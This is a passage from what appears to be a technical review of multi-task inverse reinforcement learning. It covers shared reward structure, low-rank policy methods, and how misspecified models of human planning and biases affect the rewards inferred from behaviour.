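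The two studies with people do not settle this. Ghosal and colleagues told their participants the fifth reward function as well as the other four, so their result shows that a noise level carries over from one instructed goal to another. The Lunar Lander players had the same instructions with and without the assistant. To address the doubt, an experiment would have to fit a planner on instructed tasks and test it on choices people make for their own reasons.

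People may also pursue a different reward from the one they are instructed to maximise. Ghosal and colleagues paid participants by the hour, not by score, so some may have cared more about finishing than about points. Reddy and colleagues assumed a reward that penalised speed and tilt as well as crashes, but players may have given speed and tilt less weight. In both cases, the fitting procedure would treat a difference in goals as a planning mistake. The same ambiguity arose with the language models that Abels and colleagues instructed.

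Some biases are probably more likely than others to carry over from tasks with assigned rewards to tasks where people pursue their own goals. A player who misjudges how a lander responds to its thrusters is likely to do so no matter who chose the landing site. But a food kiosk worth four points on a screen doesn't make anyone hungry, so someone who walks past it in an experiment may still stop at a real one. To measure how easily people are tempted, an observer needs to offer things they really want, but then the observer no longer knows exactly how much each person wants them.

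## Sharing structure among the rewards

Tasks with known rewards are hard to arrange, and most multi-task methods don't use them. These methods assume that the observer already knows how the demonstrator plans, and they usually model the demonstrator as a Boltzmann-rational agent with correct beliefs about the world. They also assume that each task has its own unknown reward, but that the rewards are similar. Someone who avoids stairs when carrying shopping probably also avoids them when carrying laundry, so an observer who has watched thirty errands should need less evidence to infer the reward for the next one.

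Shah and colleagues made the opposite choice, with a shared, unknown planner and rewards that can be unrelated.

### Learning which rewards to expect

In the snack-shop example, a careful observer treated the frequency of strong liking as an unknown shared by all five tasks. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf do the same for whole reward functions, placing a prior over the unknown distribution that generates the rewards of all the tasks.

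In one version of the model, the demonstrator in task i is Boltzmann-rational with its own noise level. The reciprocals of the noise levels come from a Gamma distribution whose parameters are also unknown and shared across tasks. The tasks therefore share information about the planner as well as the rewards, but only about how random the planner's choices are. A Gamma distribution produces only positive numbers, so the model excludes the negated planner by assumption.

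The rewards in this version are non-negative and sum to one over the states. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf chose this form partly to separate the reward from the noise, because the fixed sum rules out doubling all the rewards and the noise level together. The separation is incomplete because a nearly flat reward function with little noise gives the same choices as a steeper one with more noise. Which of the two is inferred depends only on the prior.

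In the other version, the observer has a prior over ε, the largest amount by which the demonstrated policy falls short of the best one in any state. This version doesn't specify the form of the demonstrator's mistakes. For each ε, the observer considers only the rewards under which the policy is at least that good, and treats them as equally likely. Suppose there are two candidate rewards, and the policy falls short by 0.1 under one and by 2 under the other. If the prior over ε is exponential with a mean of 1, the first reward has a posterior probability of about 93 per cent.

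Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf consider this prior more natural than a Boltzmann formula, which they find hard to justify. The prior is a version of the near-optimality assumption, and it allows for any bias that reduces the person's reward only slightly. But under this prior, a mistake that greatly reduces the reward is evidence that the person wanted something else. The smoker who lights up during every craving, for example, would still appear to want cigarettes.

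They tested the Boltzmann version on random worlds, with one demonstration of 50 steps per task. This version produced better policies than a model without shared structure, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks. A model that assumed the same reward in every task slowly got worse as tasks were added. The simulated demonstrators came from the same family of models that the method assumed, so the test shows how much sharing can help when the assumptions are right.

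### A common mean

According to Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the inference in that model is intractable even for worlds of moderate size. They propose a simpler way to share. For each task, their method looks for the reward rᵢ that maximises

log p(dataᵢ | rᵢ) − (η/2) · ‖rᵢ − r̄‖²,

where r̄ is the average of the current estimates for all the tasks and η sets the strength of the penalty. This is equivalent to a prior under which each reward is normally distributed around r̄ with variance 1/η.

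The penalty pulls each task's estimate toward the average over all the tasks, most strongly when the task has little data. Suppose one noisy observation, with a variance of 1, puts a person's liking for some square at 10, while the average over all the tasks is 2. With η = 4, the estimate is (10 + 4 × 2)/(1 + 4) = 3.6. If 16 such observations average 10, the estimate rises to (160 + 8)/(16 + 4) = 8.4.

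Gleave and Habryka tested the method on a 9 × 9 grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One reward function favoured silver, another gold, and a third both. All three assigned the same rewards to dirt, grass and lava. The method had no information about which squares were of the same type and had to learn a reward for each square separately. Gleave and Habryka gave it 1,000 trajectories for two of the reward functions and between 1 and 100 for the remaining one.

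With two trajectories for the remaining task, the method recovered a nearly optimal policy in all five runs. Ordinary IRL needed at least 50 trajectories even in its best run, and some of its runs still earned a negative total reward after 100. Treating all the demonstrations as if they came from one reward function worked well only for the person who liked both metals. With no trajectories from the remaining task, every method failed on the other two reward functions, so the one or two trajectories provided essential information. However, the three rewards were unusually similar, and the method probably transferred mostly the location of the lava.

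The method did not extend easily to neural networks. A small change to one weight can change a network's output a lot, so keeping the weights of two reward networks close may not keep their rewards close. Gleave and Habryka therefore used meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that a few steps of training can adapt to any of the tasks. They combined it with adversarial IRL, which trains one network to act and another to distinguish its actions from the demonstrator's. The reward comes from the second network.

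Gleave and Habryka tried this on a variant of mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car must build momentum to climb a hill. Their version had two hills, with a flag worth 100 on one and a flag worth −100 on the other. When the good flag was always on the same side, both the single-task and the multi-task methods succeeded. When its side changed at random between episodes, single-task adversarial IRL could not reliably find a good solution even after 100 trajectories. The multi-task version failed too, because meta-learning had no progress to build on. Gleave and Habryka suspect that adversarial IRL works only when the best behaviour always takes roughly the same form. They add that Xu and others got good results with a similar meta-learned method in a small navigation world with known transitions.

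### Shared components

Rewards can also share components. In Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton's *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a system learns tasks one after another and represents each reward as a combination of a few components from a shared library, which it refines with each new task. In tests with 100 tasks in each of two simulated worlds, refining the library improved the rewards inferred for earlier tasks without retraining on them.

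Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, split each reward into a known part for the task and an unknown part that all tasks share. The shared part represents common sense, such as handling fragile objects with care. In their experiments with a simulated robot arm, the shared part was a preference for moving at a certain speed. When they learned it from one task, its correlation with the true preference was only 0.18, although the agent trained alongside it imitated the expert well. Learning from several tasks raised the correlation to 0.88 on a task outside the training set.

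### Low-rank policies

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of shared components to behaviour instead of rewards. It is aimed at services with many users. If a city closes a train line, for example, commuters who care differently about speed, cost and crowding will choose different new routes, which a transport planner would like to predict. Each commuter is one task. All commuters act in the same environment and are Boltzmann-rational, with a noise level of 1 and the same known discount factor.

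The method starts from the log-odds of each action a relative to some fixed reference action a₀,

Θᵢ(s, a) = log(πᵢ(a | s)/πᵢ(a₀ | s)).

These numbers, also called policy logits, form a table with one row per task and one column for each pair of state and action. Tran and colleagues assume that the table has low rank, which means that every row is a weighted sum of the same few basis functions φ₁, …, φ_q:

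Θᵢ(s, a) = Wᵢ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + W_iq φ_q(s, a), or Θ = WΦ for the whole table.

Each task has its own weights in W, but all tasks share the basis functions in Φ. The method fits W and Φ together by maximizing the probability of the observed actions, with a penalty on large values.

In one of their simulations, with 6,561 states and 11 actions, a full table for 128 users would contain about 8.4 million log-odds, whereas four basis functions and their weights take about 263,000 numbers.

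Low-rank rewards do not guarantee low-rank policies, because planning is not a linear operation. Tran and colleagues call their assumption a structural approximation. It concerns choice probabilities, which the observer can estimate, so the observer can test it by trying different values of q. In their simulations, accuracy fell gradually when q was too small and levelled off when q was larger than necessary.

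### From log-policies to rewards

Cao and colleagues showed that a policy determines the reward up to one free number v(s) per state. Tran and colleagues next remove this freedom with an assumption about the true rewards. In the simplest version, which they use in their experiments, the rewards of the available actions average to zero in every state.

Write uᵢ for the log-policy log πᵢ, and ūᵢ(s) for its average over the actions in state s. The assumption then requires

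vᵢ(s) = −ūᵢ(s) + γ · E[vᵢ(s′)],

where the expectation covers the next state s′ if someone chose actions in s uniformly at random. Since γ is below 1, this equation has exactly one solution. The solution is a linear function of uᵢ, and so is the reward that results from it:

rᵢ = L uᵢ.

The operator L depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, but not on the task.

The assumption about averages is strong. In the house with two rooms, one of the people who crossed half the time liked the study but disliked the walk there, so their rewards don't average zero in each room. Applying L to their behaviour gives zero reward everywhere, as if they were indifferent, which makes the prediction wrong once the door starts to stick. Tran and colleagues can promise good predictions in a new environment only because they assume every task's reward satisfies the same known condition.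 They mention relaxing this assumption as future work.

Linearity also saves computation. Applying L requires solving a planning-like problem, but applying it to a weighted sum of basis functions gives the same weighted sum of their individual results. The method therefore solves q problems, one per basis function, however many tasks there are.

There is a catch, because the log-policy is not quite the low-rank table. To turn log-odds into log-probabilities, one must subtract the term

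cᵢ(s) = log Σ exp Θᵢ(s, a),

which isn't linear in the weights. Tran and colleagues skip this subtraction in their experiments and apply L directly to the log-odds, which changes the reward by L cᵢ. No amount of data removes this difference. It seems to have mattered little in their simulations. In 12 comparisons, the exact calculation was better in five, the shortcut was better in five, and two showed no clear difference. Their theorems, however, cover only the exact calculation.

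### States that a task never visits

An observer who analyses each person separately learns nothing about that person's choices in places they never go. The low-rank assumption can fill these gaps. Suppose two commuters choose between an express and a local train, and a single basis function describes both commuters' choices. At one station, the log-odds of taking the express are 1 for the first commuter and 0.5 for the second. At a second station, where the observer has seen only the first commuter, that commuter's log-odds are 2. Because there is only one basis function, the second commuter's log-odds are half the first's at every station, so they should be 1 there, a 73 per cent probability of taking the express.

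This would no longer work with two basis functions, say one for speed and one for crowding. The first commuter's choices at the other station would give only one number, but predicting the second commuter would require the separate effects of speed and crowding there. The observer would need to see at least two people at that station who weigh speed and crowding in different proportions.

Tran and colleagues turn this into a *coverage condition*. For every error in the estimate of the table Θ that the low-rank structure allows, they measure its size where the data lie, weighting each pair of task and state by its share of the observations, and divide that by the error's total size. The smallest ratio is c₀, and the condition requires it to be above zero. If c₀ is zero, some error could be confined to the pairs of tasks and states that nobody observed.

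When the condition holds, they prove that the total error in Θ shrinks roughly in proportion to √(q/n)/c₀, where n is the total number of observed choices. This result also bounds the error in the rewards and in policies for a new environment. The data need not include every pair of task and state, but the tasks observed at a state must together cover all the ways preferences vary.

To test whether this kind of coverage matters in addition to the amount of data, they deleted observations from the tasks that contributed most to one direction of variation in selected states. As a control, they deleted the same number of observations without targeting that direction. The additional error appeared mainly in the targeted direction and grew with the number of deletions.

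### Results with simulated users

The main experiments used three simulations: a grid of four rooms with coloured objects to collect, driving on a highway, and a recommender system whose users tire of a topic after enough clicks. The table shows, for 128 tasks, the correlation between inferred and true rewards in states that were never visited in the task itself but were visited in other tasks. The comparison methods either analysed each task separately, with the same reward calculation, or sorted the tasks into four clusters.

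| Simulation | Choices observed per task | Low-rank method | Separate analysis | Four clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 100 | 0.84 | −0.10 | 0.82 |
| Highway | 500 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Four rooms | 100 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Four rooms | 500 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Recommender | 100 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Recommender | 500 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

With 100 choices per task, the gain over analyzing each task separately was largest on the highway, where separate analysis failed completely. With 500 choices per task, the gain was largest in the recommender, where users avoid topics they are tired of and so leave large gaps in the data. On the highway, clustering did about as well, and separate analysis did nearly as well when each task had 10,000 choices.

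Tran and colleagues tested predictions in a changed environment only for the recommender. They made each user's favourite topic appear less and less often, which pushed users into states they hadn't visited before. The low-rank method earned the highest share of the attainable return across these changes, and its performance did not clearly decline as users spent more time in the new states. For two methods that analysed users separately, the return fell by about 17 percentage points for each additional tenth of their time that users spent in those states.

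The low-rank method's running time also grew slowly, as N^0.21 when the number of tasks N rose from 8 to 128, so 16 times as many tasks took about 1.8 times as long. Analyzing each task separately took time roughly proportional to N. At 128 tasks, the low-rank method was about 13 times faster than separate analysis on the highway, 6 times faster in the four rooms and 4 times faster in the recommender.

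More tasks did not make the inferred rewards more accurate in this test. With the amount of data per task fixed, the correlations were nearly the same for 8 tasks as for 128, perhaps because 8 tasks were enough to learn four basis functions. More tasks did help in another test, where the researchers learned the basis functions first and then fitted only the weights of new tasks. The correlation for the new tasks was about 0.15 higher when the basis functions were learned from 128 tasks instead of 8.

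### What pooling does to a shared bias

All the simulated users planned in the way that the method assumed, or close to it. Suppose instead that they share a mistaken belief about where their actions lead. Their planning then corresponds to a different operator, L̃, which uses the believed transition probabilities in place of the true ones. If their rewards satisfy the condition on averages, the true reward of task i is L̃uᵢ, but the observer calculates L applied to an estimated log-policy ûᵢ. The error is

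Lûᵢ − L̃uᵢ = L(ûᵢ − uᵢ) + (L − L̃)uᵢ.

The first term on the right is sampling error, and pooling the tasks reduces it. The second term contains no estimate, so it would be the same even if the observer had unlimited data on a million people who shared the belief.

The house with two rooms shows how this can reverse a preference. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the door always opens, but the person believes it sticks nine times out of ten. This person stays in the kitchen 25 per cent of the time and in the study 99 per cent of the time. With the believed transitions, the reward is −0.20 for staying in the kitchen and 0.20 for trying the door. With the true transitions, the observer infers 0.11 for staying and −0.11 for trying the door. The observer reasons that someone who likes the study this much, and can reach it so easily, would leave the kitchen even more often unless they liked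 staying there. In fact, the person expects the door to stick most of the time and tries it partly because they like trying it.

Suppose that many people behave like this one, and that the sampling error in each person's estimated reward for staying has a standard deviation of 1. The typical error in the average estimate is about 1.05 with one person, 0.33 with 100, and 0.31 with 10,000. Pooling makes an observer who ignores the bias more confident in a wrong answer. With 100 people, that observer would report an estimate of 0.11 with a margin of about ±0.2, which excludes the true value of −0.20.

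The same thing happens with a common mean. If a mistake moves every estimated reward in the same direction, it also moves r̄, and the penalty then keeps each task's estimate close to the wrong average. This can harm even a task in which the mistake made no difference to the behaviour, because if that task has little data, its estimate will move towards an average that the mistake has distorted through the other tasks' estimates.

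In the experiment by Glazer and colleagues, the experts moved the robot arm at a certain speed because they were rewarded for it. If human experts moved at that speed because they misjudged the controls, their behaviour would look the same, and the method would learn to reward the mistake as common sense. A wide variety of tasks would not help, since the habit would appear in all of them.

Checking the fit in the original environment does not reveal the problem either, because the inferred reward Luᵢ, combined with the planner the observer assumes, reproduces uᵢ exactly. The low-rank test does not help, since people with a shared bias can have a low-rank table of log-odds just as unbiased people can. Observing the same people in a changed environment could expose the error, because their rewards would stay the same but the predictions based on Luᵢ would generally be wrong.

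A wrong noise level does much less damage. If the true noise level is λ instead of 1 in every task, the rewards are λLuᵢ, so the observer gets only the scale wrong.

### Whether related rewards can reveal the planner

The last few sections showed that almost any planner can fit the observed policies if the rewards are unrestricted. Requiring the rewards to be related might rule out more planners, and counting parameters supports this. Suppose each task has 10 states and 3 actions, and every reward is a weighted sum of the same four unknown components. Each new task provides a policy with 20 independent numbers but adds only four unknown weights. The components contain 120 numbers, of which 16 are redundant because one can mix the components and adjust the weights to match. With seven or more tasks, there are more observations than unknown reward parameters, which leaves some for learning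 about the planner.

Two people in the house, A and B, show how this could work. A gets a reward of 1 for staying in the study and −1 for leaving it, while B gets 3 and −3. Neither cares what they do in the kitchen. Both believe the door sticks nine times out of ten, but the observer assumes they know it always opens.

| Reward for | A, true | A, inferred | B, true | B, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
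| Staying in the kitchen | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Staying in the study | 1 | 0.89 | 3 | 2.41 |

The true rewards are proportional, but the inferred ones are not. In the inferred rewards, staying in the kitchen is worth 13 per cent as much as staying in the study for A, and 24 per cent as much for B. An observer who knew that everyone's true rewards were proportional could try different beliefs about the door until the inferred rewards were proportional too. This would reveal the bias even if the observer didn't know the reward for any task.

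This reasoning works only if the restriction applies to the rewards. Tran and colleagues instead restrict the log-odds, which makes their method fast and easy to check but provides no information about the planner. In their practical version, any operator L turns a low-rank table of log-odds into low-rank rewards, so the rewards are low-rank whether the planner is right or wrong.

The example also relies on the condition that rewards average zero in each room. Without it, each person's reward would have an extra unknown for each room, and two people would not be enough to find the bias. Real rewards follow a few patterns only approximately, so the observer would have to decide whether a small departure came from a bias or from a person's unusual tastes. Even with perfect data, the restriction cannot determine the sign of the rewards, because if the rewards follow a single pattern, their negatives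 do too.

None of these methods infers a shared systematic bias together with the structure of the rewards. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's model comes closest because it learns about both the rewards and the noise, but noise is not a systematic bias. The algorithms of Shah and colleagues can learn a bias but don't use similarities among the rewards, and Schwarzer and colleagues' method needs tasks with known rewards. None of the papers proves when related but unknown rewards would identify a biased planner, or tests this in simulation, though such a result may exist elsewhere.

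## When the assumed planner is wrong or differs between tasks

Every method described so far relies on a description of the planner, whether a formula, a list of biases or a trained network, and no description of a real person will be exact. An observer may assume the wrong planner even if the person plans the same way in every task. The person may also plan differently in different tasks, and then no single planner is right.

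### Which errors leave the reward intact

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which wrong planners an observer can assume and still infer an acceptable reward. They hold the world model fixed and write f for the planner the observer assumes and g for the person's actual planner. If the true reward is r\*, the observer sees the policy g(r\*) and infers some reward r̂ such that f(r̂) = g(r\*). The assumption f is *robust* to the error if, for every r\*, every such r̂ is equivalent to r\*.

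The definition has three more conditions. The assumed planner f must be able to produce every policy that g can, so that the observer can always explain the behaviour it sees. Inference must also succeed when f is exactly right, which excludes cases where a flaw in f and an error in g happen to cancel. Finally, f and g must differ.

"Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The stricter meaning matters when the best policy isn't available. Suppose someone likes a restaurant best, then a kiosk, then going home, but goes to the restaurant 60 per cent of the time, home 30 per cent and to the kiosk 10 per cent. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with λ = 1 correctly infers that the restaurant is best, but also infers a reward for going home that is 1.1 higher than the reward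 for the kiosk. The observer would therefore give bad advice when the restaurant is closed.

Skalse and Abate work out the tolerated errors for the three most common assumptions.

| Assumed planner | Real planners for which the optimal policies come out right | Real planners for which the whole ranking comes out right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any that gives every action some probability and the optimal actions the highest | Boltzmann-rational with another noise level |
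| Optimal with a bonus for varied behaviour | No simple description | The same kind with another weight on the bonus |

The middle row shows that the observer can still infer the reward when a person's slips don't follow the Boltzmann formula, even if the noise level depends on what the person wants. But a systematic bias often changes the person's most frequent action, and the observer then gets the reward wrong. This happens when the naive discounter on the two-lane grid turns off to the kiosk.

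### Slight errors in patience or physics

The same paper also considers planners that have the right form but a slightly wrong setting. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards with a distance that runs from 0, when the rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, the distance between a reward and its opposite. If the observer has the discount factor wrong by any amount, they cannot guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one, and two rewards at that distance are almost unrelated. This holds whenever actions make some difference to where the person goes. The same is true if the observer has the transition probabilities wrong.

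A small example shows how a tiny error can do so much damage. Suppose pressing a button gives a person a pleasure of 0.8 and opens a second screen that the person doesn't care about. With λ = 1, the person presses it 69 per cent of the time. The person's discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. The observer might infer the correct reward of 0.8. But a reward of 100 for pressing and a penalty of 111.46 on the second screen fits the behaviour just as well, because

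100 − 0.89 × 111.46 ≈ 0.8.

With this reward and the person's real discount factor, pressing the button would be worth 100 − 0.9 × 111.46 ≈ −0.3. A helper who trusted this reward and later learned the real discount factor would keep the person away from the button.

A small error in the transition probabilities can also mislead the observer if the reward can depend on where an action leads. A reward of 1,000 for sliding on ice and −111.1 for staying upright averages to zero when the chance of sliding is 10 per cent, but to about 11 when the chance is 11 per cent. An observer who is wrong about the chance by one percentage point can therefore mistake indifference for a strong preference.

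Both examples need large rewards that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such rewards in advance can remove the problem. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, as in Shah and colleagues' problem, it can't vary with the state that the action leads to, so the argument about transition probabilities no longer applies. If only a single transition carries a reward, the argument about discount factors fails too. These restrictions help only if they are true of the person's reward. Even then they don't guarantee success, because a Boltzmann-based ranking is correct only when the error affects behaviour in the same way as a change in the noise level.

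A further theorem shows that arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy can turn the inferred reward into its opposite. It applies to any planner whose policy changes gradually as the reward changes, including the Boltzmann-rational one. The reversal happens when the person is nearly indifferent, since someone who picks tea 50.1 per cent of the time behaves almost exactly like someone who picks it 49.9 per cent of the time. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't prevent this, because one can add a large reward that affects no choice.

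An observer with limited data always gets the policy slightly wrong, so the theorem applies to every real case. The resulting error may do little harm, however, because the distance ignores scale and counts the reversal of even a trivial preference as the worst possible error. A person who only slightly prefers tea loses little when a helper brings coffee. The danger is greater when a person's choices are so noisy that they barely reveal even important preferences.

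### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong and colleagues study the same question with a less demanding measure. They describe the reward by a few parameters θ, such as the value of a goal, and measure how far the inferred θ̂ is from the true θ\*. They measure the error in the assumed planner by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies agree and increases as they become more different.

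Their negative result applies when actions come from a continuous range. For any set of observations and any assumed planner, they construct a real planner that is as close to the assumed one as you like but leads to an error in θ near the largest possible. In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether the demonstrator prefers high or low numbers. The demonstrator matches the assumed planner unless θ is below 0.001, when it overrates a tiny interval around one particular action by a factor of a billion. If the interval is narrow enough, the two policies are practically the same. But if that action is at the top of the range and is the only one the observer sees, the observer infers that θ is near 1 when it is actually near 0.

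Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely to happen in practice because the construction places the bias exactly where the data fall. Their positive result excludes it with an assumption called strong log-concavity. As θ changes, the logarithm of each action's probability must follow a curve that bends downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some c > 0. The expected squared error then satisfies

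E[(θ̂ − θ\*)²] ≤ (2/c) · KL,

where KL is the divergence between the real and the assumed policy at the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits.

With unlimited data, the observer picks the θ̂ that fits best under the assumed planner. The true θ\* fits worse, but the divergence limits how much worse. Because the fit curve has a minimum curvature, any value that fits almost as well as θ̂ must lie near it, including θ\*. The bound applies to the squared error, so cutting the divergence to a hundredth cuts the bound on the error itself only to a tenth.

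Log-concavity fails if an action becomes less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give the example of a 3 × 3 grid where going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A detour that makes sense only for intermediate preferences would have the same effect.

They also derive bounds on the divergence for two biases. For a wrong discount factor, the bound is

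KL ≤ 2 · |A| · R · |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)),

where |A| is the number of actions, R the largest reward, γ̃ the assumed discount factor and γ\* the person's. The bound shrinks to zero with the error, but it can be very loose. Their test grids had five actions, a reward of 3 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.98. For a demonstrator who used 0.97 instead, the formula gives 500, which guarantees nothing about a θ that the observer already knows to lie between 1 and 4.

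The simulation results were much better than these bounds guarantee. On three grids, with either myopic or overconfident demonstrators, the error in θ grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The same was true in a version of Lunar Lander where θ was the position of the landing pad and the simulated demonstrators either misjudged the thrusters or had not finished learning to fly.

Hong and colleagues then collected flights from 10 people and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers started with a near-optimal model of the player and mixed in more and more of the imitation network. As the model came closer to the human policy, the estimate of the pad's position improved steadily.

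That is encouraging, but each step in the test moved the model straight towards the right answer. Researchers revising a theory of human planning don't know which changes will do that, and may correct one bias while making another worse. The unknown reward in the test was also a single number. Skalse and Abate object that the analysis assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and that two rewards with similar parameters can still lead to very different behaviour.

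### Information in biased behaviour

A bias can help an observer infer rewards if the observer models it correctly. Chan and colleagues compared rational and biased demonstrators in 20 small random worlds, each with 64 possible reward functions, and always gave the observer the correct planner. Every type of bias except one based on loss aversion led to better inferences than rational behaviour at one or more strengths, but extreme strengths often made inference worse.

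A rational person may act the same way for many different rewards. An optimal planner always takes the better of two options, however small the difference, but how often a Boltzmann-rational person makes mistakes also shows how strong their preference is. Chan and colleagues prove that in some worlds rational behaviour contains no information about the reward, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies it completely.

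Their driving simulation shows the same effect for myopia. A car has to merge, and the observer considers four possible rewards, which differ partly in how much the driver cares about speed. A far-sighted driver, who plans seven steps ahead, merges between two other cars under all four rewards. A myopic driver, who plans only three steps ahead, goes off the road to overtake if speed matters enough and merges otherwise. Identifying the reward completely would take 1.39 nats of information. The far-sighted driver's behaviour provided 0.004 nats, while the myopic driver's provided 0.70, enough to halve the number of plausible rewards.

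The benefit depends on assuming the right planner, but an approximately right one may be enough. When the observer knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength, the inferences were in many cases still much better than under the Boltzmann assumption. The same was true when the observer confused two types of myopia, mistaking a driver with a short horizon for one with a low discount factor, or the reverse.

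### Why these findings are compatible

The three papers seem to disagree about whether assuming a slightly wrong planner causes large errors in the inferred reward, but they make different assumptions about what the observer already knows. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and look for the worst case. Hong and colleagues leave one or a few numbers unknown and assume that the data determine them. Chan and colleagues choose from a short list of rewards and average over simulated cases.

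In the button example, an observer who already knows that the second screen is worth nothing has only one number left to infer, and will infer 0.8 with either discount factor. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour in one world leaves one free number per state even when the planner is known exactly. The enormous rewards that cancel each other are possible only because of this freedom.

Chan and colleagues' result on informative biases is consistent with the others because it concerns how far the person is from rational, while misspecification concerns how far the person is from the observer's model. Even a strong bias does no harm to inference if the observer models it correctly, though a nearly rational person can mislead an observer who places few restrictions on the reward.

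In the multi-task problem, prior knowledge of the rewards can move the observer from the pessimistic case to the optimistic one, but more tasks do not, because each task brings its own unknown reward. An observer can tolerate an approximate planner if they know that a task involves only a goal of unknown value and some obstacles, but not if they allow an arbitrary reward in every state.

### Whether biases carry over between domains

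So far, we have assumed that the person plans the same way in every task. Psychologists and economists have tested this assumption by measuring the same people in several areas of life, and the results are mixed.

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk taking. The measures were questionnaires, games with money at stake, and questions about habits such as smoking. People's descriptions of themselves pointed to a general taste for risk, which was stable in 109 participants who took the measures again six months later. But these descriptions correlated only weakly with what people did in the games, which is a difficulty for IRL because it has to fit the planner to behaviour.

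*How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) compares employees' choices in six areas of insurance and investment. Employees who bought more cover in one kind of insurance tended to buy more in the others, but the link with investment choices was much weaker. By the paper's estimate, a single attitude to risk could explain all six choices for at most 30 per cent of the employees.

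The pattern looks similar for impatience. In *Individual laboratory-measured discount rates predict field behavior*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2008) measured how 555 people discounted delayed money and compared the results with habits such as exercise and smoking. The discount rate's correlation with any single habit was at most 0.28, so it accounted for at most 8 per cent of the variation in that habit. When they combined several habits into one index, the correlation rose to as much as 0.38.

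Overconfidence can even become underconfidence on a different task. *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) found that people tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. A single exponent n, like the one in the overconfident planner on the two-lane grid, could not describe both.

These findings are evidence against a planner with identical settings in every domain, but the weak correlations partly have other causes. Measurements of a single person are noisy, which lowers any correlation. Whether someone smokes also depends on how much they enjoy cigarettes, which is part of the reward. Two equally impatient people with different tastes can have different habits, so impatience and smoking could be weakly correlated even if each person's planner were the same in every domain. To test whether it is, a study would have to measure the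 same bias in several domains while controlling for what each person wants.

### Letting the planner vary a little

An observer need not choose between one planner for all tasks and an unrelated planner for each. A *hierarchical* model gives each task its own planner setting θᵢ and assumes that these settings cluster around the person's average:

θᵢ ~ Normal(θ̄, σ²).

Here θ̄ is the person's typical setting and σ is how much it varies from task to task. If σ = 0, the planner is fully shared. If σ is very large, each task stands alone. The Bayesian formula for a shared planner changes only slightly. Let mᵢ(θᵢ) again be the average likelihood of the behaviour in task i over the possible rewards. Then

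p(θ̄, σ | data) ∝ p(θ̄, σ) · Π ∫ p(θᵢ | θ̄, σ) · mᵢ(θᵢ) dθᵢ.

The main effect is on how confident the observer should be about a new task. Suppose θᵢ is the logarithm of a hyperbolic discounter's impatience k, that σ = 0.5, and that one known-reward task measures θᵢ with a standard error of 0.5. After m such tasks, the observer's uncertainty about the next θ has variance

σ² + (σ² + 0.5²)/m.

The standard deviation is 0.59 with five tasks and still 0.50 with a thousand, because the new task has its own deviation, which the observer cannot learn from earlier tasks. An observer who assumed a fully shared planner would instead calculate 0.22 and 0.016, and would be far too confident after a thousand tasks.

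This uncertainty makes the inferred reward uncertain too. At the opening on the two-lane grid, the kiosk is one move away and the restaurant is five. If a person with k = 1 goes to the kiosk, then, ignoring noise, the restaurant is worth at most (1 + 5)/(1 + 1) = 3 times as much to them as the kiosk. If the observer's best guess is k = 1 but log k could be off by 1 either way, that limit could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.9.

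The observer also needs evidence about the variation σ. Tasks with unrestricted, unknown rewards can't provide it, but tasks with known rewards or a shared reward can. These tasks should come from different domains, because five tasks about money don't show how much a person's impatience changes when the choice is about food. A hierarchical model covers only changes in the planner's settings. If people use a different rule of thumb for each kind of task, as Shah and colleagues expect, the observer also needs several forms of planner.

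### Testing the planner in a domain it has not seen

An observer who knows the rewards for tasks in several domains can test whether a planner carries over between them. The observer fits the planner to all but one domain, then uses it with the known rewards to predict behaviour in the remaining one. The observer should hold out a whole domain at a time, because if random tasks were held out, the fitting data would still include tasks from every domain, and a planner that behaved differently in each could still pass.

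For the hyperbolic discounter who chose between a reward of 2 now and 4 later, the fitted planner, with k = 1 and λ = 1, predicts an even split when the delay is one step. If the same person is offered food with the same known values and waits 70 times out of 100, the result is four standard errors from the prediction. The observer should then stop using the shared setting for food or increase σ.

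The observer must not infer the reward in the held-out domain from the behaviour the planner is supposed to predict. If the reward is fixed in advance, an error in the reward can't compensate for an error in the planner. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, the method that best predicted behaviour on new grids had recovered almost none of the reward. In a second test, which is closer to the real purpose, the observer infers the reward in the held-out domain as if it were unknown, then compares the result with the true reward.

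### Bounding the mistakes instead of describing them

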